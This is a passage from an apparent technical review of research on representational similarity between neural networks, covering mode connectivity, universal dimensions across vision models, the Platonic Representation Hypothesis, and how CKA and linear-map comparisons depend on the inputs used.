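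Lubana and colleagues then looked for paths of low loss between the two networks' weights. A straight path consists of all the blends (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and t runs from 0 to 1. They found no straight path that kept accuracy high between a network that relied on the box and one that did not, even after reordering the units to align the networks. They did find curved paths that kept accuracy high, but not when they altered the images. They conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight path of low loss joins them, even after allowing for symmetries such as reordering.

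Their theoretical argument depends on activation patterns, which record which ReLU units are on for a given input. Two networks match in activation patterns on a dataset D if a single reordering π of the second network's units gives

wⱼ · x > 0 exactly when w′_π(j) · x > 0, for every unit j and every input x in D

Here wⱼ and w′_π(j) are the incoming weights of the paired units. The units match one-to-one, but only in whether they are on or off, and only on D.

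For a simple network with one hidden layer, they prove that a straight path of zero loss requires such a match. Suppose a unit's weighted sum on some input is 2 in one network and −2 in the other. The unit then outputs 2 in the first network and 0 in the second, an average of 1. But halfway along the path, its weighted sum is 0 and so is its output. Every hidden unit in this network has the same positive outgoing weight, so no other unit can make up the shortfall, and the network's output is too low.

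From this, Lubana and colleagues derive that no straight path joins networks that rely on cues of different complexity. Their conjecture is the converse, that networks with no straight path between them rely on different cues. Support for the conjecture comes mainly from the experiments.

Another suggested test is to compare how many units are on for each input, but equal counts don't guarantee a match. Suppose one network has a unit that is on for inputs 1 and 2 and another that is on for inputs 3 and 4. In a second network, one unit is on for inputs 1 and 3 and the other for inputs 2 and 4. Both networks have one unit on for every input, yet no reordering of the units makes their patterns agree.

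Networks often still relied on the boxes after fine-tuning on images without them. In one case, after fine-tuning on 2,500 such images, accuracy was 98.4 percent with the box in its usual place and 23.6 percent with the box in a random place. The researchers then trained the network to have no straight low-loss path to its earlier weights, and to have similar average activations with and without the box. The two accuracies became 71.5 and 73.4 percent. What two networks share can therefore depend on their earlier training data as well as the most recent.

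Lubana and colleagues allowed only for reordering neurons, because they thought other symmetries were unlikely to matter in networks found by ordinary training. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* later found low-loss paths by also allowing rotations, which casts doubt on that assumption. When researchers find no straight low-loss path between two networks, they may therefore just not have aligned the networks well enough.

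### Dimensions that recur across 162 vision models

Planting a cue tests one feature at a time. To find out which features recur widely, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 existing models on 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. For each model, they took the activations of the layer before the output and calculated how similar every pair of images was, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then approximated this table, S, as

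S ≈ WWᵀ

where W has one row per image, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a "dimension" that gives every image a score, which might be high for animals or for red things. Because every model received the same images, the researchers could compare these columns directly without first fitting a map between activation spaces.

For every pair of models, they matched dimensions one-to-one by squared cosine similarity. A dimension's universality is its average similarity to its partners in the 161 other models, corrected for the similarity that remains after shuffling the images. Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The practical ceiling is below 1 because repeated runs of the method on the same model typically agreed at only 0.84. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near the bottom, so the method and the images alone don't explain the matches.

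Human raters found no common theme in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions but in only 4 percent of the most universal ones, which mostly grouped images by meaning. Many dimensions differed between models, and the universal ones contributed no more to a model's table of similarities than the model-specific ones did.

Mahner and colleagues then compared models that differed mainly in one respect. CLIP models in the table learn to match images with captions:

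| What varied | Models compared | Effect on average universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 trained on ImageNet-1K | Not significant |
| Training task, with the same images | 23 ResNet-50 networks | Significant, with the highest scores for recognising objects and scenes |
| Method of training without labels | 10 ResNet-50 networks | Not significant |
| Learning from captions, images or both | 9 vision transformers | Not significant |
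| ImageNet-1K or the larger ImageNet-21K | 12 of matched architectures | Not significant |
| Web dataset | 7 CLIP models | Less variation than in random groups of seven |

They conclude that no single choice of architecture, objective or data accounts for universality, but this is too strong a claim about data. ImageNet-1K is a subset of the full ImageNet collection, and the seven CLIP datasets all consist of captioned images from the web, so the models in these comparisons learned about much the same kinds of things. Scores differed more when the data did. A model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while otherwise similar models trained on varied object images scored between 0.102 and 0.106. An effect is also easy to miss in small groups of models. For the nine vision transformers, the estimated effect was large but could not be distinguished from chance.

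Averages can also hide an effect of shared data. Suppose half the models are trained on one dataset and half on another, and dimensions match at 0.4 between models with the same data but at 0.1 between models with different data. Each model's average score would then be about 0.25, so the two groups would have about the same average. A direct test would compare the scores of individual pairs.

Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted human judgments of similarity (a correlation of 0.76) and activity in the visual cortex of macaques (0.74). Mahner and colleagues suggest that universal dimensions reflect the visual world itself. Shared data could explain part of the match with people, since people chose the photographs and wrote many of the labels and captions, but it less easily explains the match with macaques.

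### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of the idea that the world itself makes networks alike. It proposes that networks trained on different data, for different objectives, "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the hypothesis, images and text are like the shadows, and larger models trained on more varied data recover more of the world behind them.

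Huh and colleagues suggest three causes for networks learning similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, which is the idea behind contravariance theory. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency grows with size, which further limits how they can differ.

Their evidence comes mainly from neighbour overlap. For each input, they find the k inputs with the most similar activations in each model and calculate the fraction of these neighbours that the two models share. The score is the average of this fraction across inputs. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models. For this comparison, they gave the vision models pictures from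 Wikipedia and the language models the captions.

The highest of these scores was about 0.16. With k = 10, two models with that score would share an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. With 1,000 inputs, unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a difference that needs explaining.

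They also derive what the shared representation would be in an idealised world made up of separate events. Each kind of data records every event in its own way, without losing or confusing any. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together from random pairs. With enough data and capacity, its activation vectors f satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ) + constant

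where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If they do so four times as often as chance, the logarithm is about 1.39. Pictures of two events occur together exactly as often as sentences about them, so networks trained on pictures and on sentences end up with the same dot products, apart from the constant. If the constants and the layers' widths are equal too, the two sets of vectors differ only by a rotation. The derivation therefore predicts a linear match but gives no reason to expect matching units.

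Real data don't meet these assumptions. Huh and colleagues note that a picture can't easily express a belief in freedom of speech, and that words may not capture the experience of watching an eclipse. More detailed captions brought language models closer to vision models, as expected if missing information limits the match. Huh and colleagues also accept that specialised systems might not converge, and that researchers' shared preferences and hardware may make models more alike.

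### Shared world or shared data

A rival explanation is that models match because they learn from much the same data. Li, Vu and colleagues point out that GPT, Llama and PaLM models all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, as well as on Wikipedia and books. Their experiment with shared images shows that training on the same examples can make small networks more similar. The result doesn't refute the Platonic account, which would also predict some similarity between networks trained on entirely separate images from the same distribution.

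If "shared data" means shared statistics rather than shared documents, the two explanations are nearly the same. The derivation by Huh and colleagues depends on how often things occur together, so it predicts that networks will differ if these frequencies differ in their training data. The planted boxes fit this prediction, since adding them changed both what occurred together and what the networks relied on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes a modest reading of the hypothesis, that models converge on shared statistical structure, from the stronger claim that they recover the structure of reality. It argues that the hypothesis in its present form has not met the standard for the stronger claim.

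The fixed-image experiment offers some support for the idea that shared tasks cause convergence, although the more detailed labels may explain part of the rise. For language models, task and data are hard to separate because the task is to predict the data. Li, Vu and colleagues, for example, count predicting Shakespeare and predicting computer code as separate tasks.

Models trained only on images and models trained only on text learn similar representations, which shared documents can't easily explain. This similarity is the best evidence for the Platonic account, but it is modest, and it may partly reflect that people chose both what to photograph and what to write about.

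Architecture may also contribute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data statistics. Mahner and colleagues' untrained vision networks shared almost nothing with other models on their measure, so the size of architecture's contribution depends on the models and the measure. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found higher CKA among three models that process text from left to right than between any of them and FLAN-T5, whose encoder processes text in both directions. Neighbour overlap did not show this difference. The paper tentatively attributes the similarity among most of its models to shared data statistics but does not settle the question.

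Researchers also disagree about whether similarity grows with scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports that the link between performance and similarity appears only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected similarity scores for the inflation caused by greater model width and depth. Neighbour overlap still grew with model size, but most of the growth in CKA disappeared, so they propose that models converge only on which inputs are close together. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction can remove the growth in CKA when it is applied to the best score over many pairs of layers. Whether models also converge on the whole arrangement of inputs therefore remains an open question.

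Researchers could help distinguish the explanations by repeating the Duke experiment at several model sizes, with training sets that share no documents or sources. If similarity kept growing with size, shared documents could not be the reason. Researchers could then change how often things occur together in one set, for example by including far more photographs of cows on beaches. Both sets would still show the real world, but if networks mainly learn the statistics of their data, cows and beaches should move closer together only in the networks trained on the changed set.

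## How a match holds on some inputs and fails on others

Training data affects what two networks have in common, but how well they appear to match also depends on the inputs used to compare them. The same two trained networks can match closely on photographs and poorly on sketches. They can also represent the differences between dogs and cars in similar ways, but not the differences between individual dogs.

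### Three mappings, layer by layer

*Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) varied both the mapping and the inputs. The researchers trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, using two ResNet and two VGG designs. For each layer, they fitted a linear map, a Procrustes rotation and a permutation that pairs single units, and scored each by the correlation between the mapped activations and the real ones. They used five-fold cross-validation, repeatedly fitting each map on four-fifths of the images and testing it on the rest. In convolutional layers, they used only the activation at the centre of the image, but a randomly chosen position gave similar results.

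The permutation scored lowest, the rotation higher, and the linear map only slightly higher than the rotation. The linear map can also stretch the space, but this added little, so two copies of a network keep much the same distances between images. The same was true of vision transformers and of copies of Pythia-160M.

Pairing units gave scores between 0.20 and 0.80, depending on the layer and the design. Rotating one network's axes at random lowered the score in every layer of the ImageNet classifiers. Kapoor and colleagues report drops of 10 to 202 percent for ResNet-18, presumably relative to the rotated score, since a positive score can't drop by more than 100 percent of its original value without turning negative. If so, the most sensitive layer matched about three times as well on its original axes as on the rotated ones. Rotation made no clear difference in vision transformers, as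 expected for a residual stream without fixed axes.

All three scores were highest in the earliest layers and fell with depth. But a high score in an early layer is weak evidence of learned features, because the first layers of untrained copies also match well. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that these layers are close to linear functions of the image even before training. Training raised the average rotation score by 145 percent in the first half of the network and by 494 percent in the second half.

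Most of the similarity appeared during the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy peaked. Kapoor and colleagues take this timing as evidence that networks become alike because they share inputs and architecture. Contravariance would instead attribute the similarity to the demands of the task. But one pass through ImageNet includes more than a million labelled images, from which a classifier can learn a good deal about the task. The researchers did not measure when during that pass the similarity appeared.

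Two other results support their view better. ResNets trained without labels followed the same course. The similarity between Pythia copies peaked after 8 to 10 billion tokens, although their predictions kept improving up to 300 billion. Later progress on the task therefore added little similarity, at least on this measure.

### Sketches, silhouettes and noise

Kapoor and colleagues then tested the ImageNet classifiers on 17 sets of unusual images, including sketches, silhouettes, photographs of one object with the texture of another, and pictures with added noise. Early layers matched about as well on these images as on ordinary ones, but later layers matched less well. In the later layers, the match was closer on sets where the classifiers were more accurate.

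The cross-validation suggests that the researchers fitted a new rotation for each set of images. If so, the decline in later layers occurs because the copies arrange unusual images differently, not because the researchers fitted a rotation on one set of images and applied it to another.

The size of the decline is harder to interpret because the unusual images come from only 16 broad categories, while the ordinary ones come from the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet test set. Having fewer categories could itself change the score. A better baseline would use the same number of undistorted photographs from the same 16 categories.

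### From one dataset to another

Two models that look similar on one dataset may not look similar on another. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets, including everyday objects, aircraft and medical images. They computed CKA for all 2,016 pairs of models on each dataset, then correlated these scores between every pair of datasets.

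The average correlation was 0.756, so the pairs of models that are most similar on one dataset tend to be most similar on others. But the correlation would be 1 even if every CKA score were half as large on the second dataset, so a pair with a CKA of 0.8 on ImageNet need not score close to 0.8 on medical images. The scores did vary between datasets, especially for pairs with middling similarity. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues also reports that changing the input distribution significantly changes CKA and Procrustes scores, but that the scores on familiar and unfamiliar inputs remain correlated.

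The training objective affected how consistent scores were across datasets more than architecture or model size did. Scores were most consistent for self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and least consistent when one model had learned from labels and the other from captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features carry over less well to images outside those categories.

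The sample of models makes it hard to separate the effect of the training objective from the effect of the training data, because every model trained on ImageNet-21K learned from labels, and only models trained on captions used the largest datasets.

Self-supervised models also learn from very different tasks, which Ciernik and colleagues mention as another possible reason for the result. More varied models can produce a higher correlation without having more stable scores. Suppose each dataset adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the true similarity of every pair. If the true similarities have a standard deviation of 0.15, the correlation between datasets is 0.9. If their standard deviation is only 0.05, the correlation is 0.5, although the scores are just as noisy.

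The link between similarity and accuracy also depended on the dataset. Many pairs of accurate models had low CKA similarity on ImageNet, but accurate models were also similar on datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers. Support for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis can therefore depend on which images researchers use to test it.

### Agreement on a single image

CKA gives one score for a whole set of images, which can hide the images on which models disagree. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, developed a score for each image. Their method works as follows:

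1. Add zeros to the narrower models' activation vectors until all the models have the same width, then average the models' tables of activations to make a template.
2. Rotate each model's activations to fit the template as closely as possible, and recompute the template as the average of the rotated tables. Repeat until it stops changing.
3. Apply the fitted rotations to new images. An image's score is the average cosine similarity between its vectors, taken over all pairs of models.

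The final template is called a barycentre, or centre of mass. The researchers fitted rotations for 21 supervised vision models on 45,000 ImageNet images and tested them on another 5,000. In a typical test, they took an image's vector in one model and looked for the nearest vector in another. Depending on the model, the nearest vector belonged to the same image 64 to 87 percent of the time, compared with 0.02 percent by chance.

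The average correlation between matching coordinates was only 0.35 to 0.53, so the rotated vectors were not nearly equal to their counterparts. A vector can be closer to its counterpart than to 4,999 others even when the two differ this much.

Vision models agreed most on clear, typical pictures and least on cluttered or ambiguous ones. Mostly the same images had high agreement scores whether Saha and colleagues used convolutional networks or transformers, but scores from untrained networks were largely unrelated to those from trained ones. For language models, everyday scenes scored highest, and technical statements and sentence fragments scored lowest. More predictable sentences tended to score higher, although the correlation was only 0.19 after the researchers controlled for other properties.

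Saha and colleagues describe the score as independent of the surrounding images, which is true only once the rotations are fixed, because the rotations depend on the images used to fit them. They checked this with single categories. Fitting on birds alone, for example, gave bird images much the same relative scores as fitting on many categories that included birds. When they left a category out of the fitting, its scores were largely unrelated to its scores when they included it.

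### A test that separates two kinds of failure

The failure on left-out categories could occur even if both models represent those categories in the same way. Fitting a rotation without birds provides no information about directions along which only birds vary, so the rotation may map those directions wrongly. Alternatively, the models may represent birds differently, in which case a better-fitted rotation would not help.

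To separate these explanations, a researcher can refit the map on some of the new inputs and test it on the rest. It also helps to fit one map on the old and new inputs together. The possible results are:

| Original map on new inputs | Map refitted on new inputs | One map fitted on both sets | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | The match extends to the new inputs |
| Poor | Good | Good | The original inputs left part of the map undetermined |
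| Poor | Good | Poor | The networks match on each set, but through different maps |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | The networks do not match linearly on the new inputs |

In the earlier example of networks A and D, refitting corrects the map from A to D but not the one from D to A, so these maps illustrate the second and last rows.

As an example of the third row, suppose one network has a unit with activation z and another has a unit with activation |z|. Multiplying z by 1 gives a perfect match when z is positive, and multiplying it by −1 does when z is negative. But if z is distributed symmetrically around zero, the best single linear map for all inputs explains none of the variance.

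Even when refitting fails, the second network may contain the information in a nonlinear form. A more flexible map can test for this if there is enough data to fit it. The refitted map also needs about as many inputs as the original did, because a small sample alone could make the networks look different.

Saha and colleagues ran a check close to this test. Fitting on the category alone gave similar relative scores to fitting on a mixture that includes it, which suggests that the original map was undetermined for the missing category. But they compared which images scored higher or lower, not how much the models agreed overall. To show that the models match well on that category, they would also need to report the average agreement under each fit.

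### When a map between language models fails to transfer

*Thinking in Different Spaces* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reports a more severe failure in linear maps between 20 pairs of language models. The researchers fitted the maps using the activation at the last token of each question. On new questions of the same kind, the maps explained about 50 percent of the variance for TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and about 40 percent for GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems. When the researchers shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting, explained variance fell below zero.

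The maps performed much worse when moved between datasets. Their average explained variance was −3.83 from TruthfulQA to GSM8K and −1.73 in the other direction. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular parts of activation space.

A simpler explanation is that there was too little data to determine the maps. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and the researchers used 70 percent of them for fitting. Each map therefore had only about 570 examples, while one of the source models has 8,192 coordinates. Many different maps fit that data almost equally well, and the data give no basis for choosing the one that also works on arithmetic.

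A negative score this large does not require perpendicular spaces either. If a map made the same prediction for every arithmetic problem, about two standard deviations from the true average, its explained variance would be close to −4. A change in average activation between the datasets could therefore account for much of the failure.

The maps fitted on GSM8K worked fairly well on other GSM8K problems, so the models match to some extent on both datasets. The experiments did not include a single map fitted on both. If such a map did about as well as the separate maps, the original failure would be weak evidence about how the models represent arithmetic.

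Armstrong and colleagues also found that rotations alone did worse than the shuffled maps, whereas Kapoor and colleagues found that rotations did almost as well as linear maps. The two papers' use of different scores may explain part of this difference. If a prediction is always three times the true value, its correlation with the truth is 1, but its explained variance is −3 when the true values average zero. Armstrong and colleagues' rotations included neither a change of scale nor an added constant, and their study compared different models instead of copies of one design.

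Whether a match holds also depends on the layer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, found that linear maps between independently trained language models failed almost entirely in early and middle layers and worked only in the last one or two. But in Kapoor and colleagues' image networks, the earliest layers matched best. Those networks shared an architecture and received identical pixels, while the language models often split text into tokens differently. Gorbett and Jana conclude that their models share a way of representing outputs, which does not show that the models reason in the same way.

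### Predicting where models will disagree

One model's activations can help predict whether other models will represent an input differently. In *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) compared three vision models. For each image, they found the 50 nearest neighbours among the ImageNet training images in each model, then averaged one model's neighbour overlap with each of the other two. They then trained a small network to predict this score from the first model's activation vector alone.

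On new ImageNet pictures, the predicted and actual scores had correlations of 0.71 to 0.75, depending on which model supplied the vector, so the prediction accounted for about half of the variation in agreement. Some of this could come from predicting how unusual the first model's own neighbours were. To rule this out, Ma and colleagues left the first model out of the score and predicted agreement among three other models. The correlation was still 0.58, so one model's vector contains some information about where others disagree.

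The prediction worked less well on unfamiliar inputs. Without retraining, its correlations on nine other image datasets ranged from 0.41 to 0.66. Light noise made little difference, but the correlation fell to 0.39 at the highest of five noise levels. The prediction is therefore less reliable on badly distorted images, where Ma and colleagues' examples suggest that the models' neighbours diverge.

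Predicted disagreement was also only weakly related to classification errors. Across nine datasets, the average rank correlation with a measure of prediction error was 0.21. The predictor may be more useful for choosing which images to inspect than for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the predictor learns about individual images. If models generally agree more about some categories than others, the predictor could do fairly well just by recognising the category. Measuring the correlation within each category would show whether it does more than that.

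### Dogs are not cars

Categories can also inflate CKA. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that, on images from many categories, CKA mainly measures whether models separate the categories. Two competent classifiers both place dogs away from cars, so their CKA score can be high even if they differ in which individual dogs they represent as similar.

A network's table of activations, with one row per image, can be split into X = M + W. Each row of M holds the average activations for that image's category, and each row of W holds the image's deviations from those averages. If all the images belong to one category, every row of M is the same. CKA subtracts each unit's average over the images, which removes M and leaves only W.

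Suppose two networks have two units each. The first unit is the same in both and depends only on whether the image shows a dog or a car. The second varies within each category and is unrelated between the networks. If the first unit has three times the variance of the second, CKA on dogs and cars together is 3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9. Among dogs alone, the first unit is constant, so CKA is 0. Similarly, a linear map from one network to the other would explain 75 percent of the variance on all the images and none among dogs.

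The Re-Align Workshop paper *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning method in a competition to find 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models differed most. The entrants began with 6,250 ImageNet pictures of dogs and their wild relatives, then used 25 models to search for the images with the lowest average CKA. The average CKA across the full set of models was about 0.45.

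This result shows that the choice of images can lower CKA, but it does not isolate the effect of removing categories. The search selected images on which models disagree, so the score is close to a worst case for dogs. The images also cover 118 breeds and 7 wild species, which an ImageNet classifier learns to separate, so they still contain categories on which models can agree. Comparing random dog images with random images from many categories would better estimate the effect.

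The same team also won a track that asked for the 20 most similar models. The Re-Align Workshop's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports that the team expected vision transformers to be the most similar, but its search selected mostly small convolutional networks, whose average CKA was 0.76. The team suggests that limited capacity forces these networks towards similar solutions. This seems to conflict with Huh and colleagues' claim that larger models converge, but the competition did not vary size while holding the design fixed. It also used CKA, so the small networks may mainly agree on categories.

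### What to report with a match

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which and how many inputs the researchers used to fit the map. A report should describe the test inputs separately, including whether they come from the same distribution and how many categories they cover. Yamins and Nayebi note that a CKA score from a finite sample establishes similarity only for the sampled activations, unless that sample is enough to determine how the networks behave on the whole task. Circuits need the same caution because a search can find different circuits on different samples of inputs.

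The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. Shuffling the pairs of activations shows whether a map depends on pairing activations from the same input, but even untrained networks can pass this test. As *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) explains, similar images tend to produce similar activations in the early layers of any network, including a random one. The paper therefore adjusts CKA for the similarities between inputs. Comparing untrained networks on the same inputs also gives an estimate of this effect.

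An average can also hide a complete failure. If a map explains 95 percent of the variance on 19 of 20 equally common types of input and none on the last, the average is still about 90 percent. Reporting the worst category or dataset, with enough examples to measure it reliably, is usually more informative than reporting the single worst input, which may be a damaged file or a mislabelled picture. Refitting the map on that group then helps to show whether the original map failed to generalize to it or the networks differ there.
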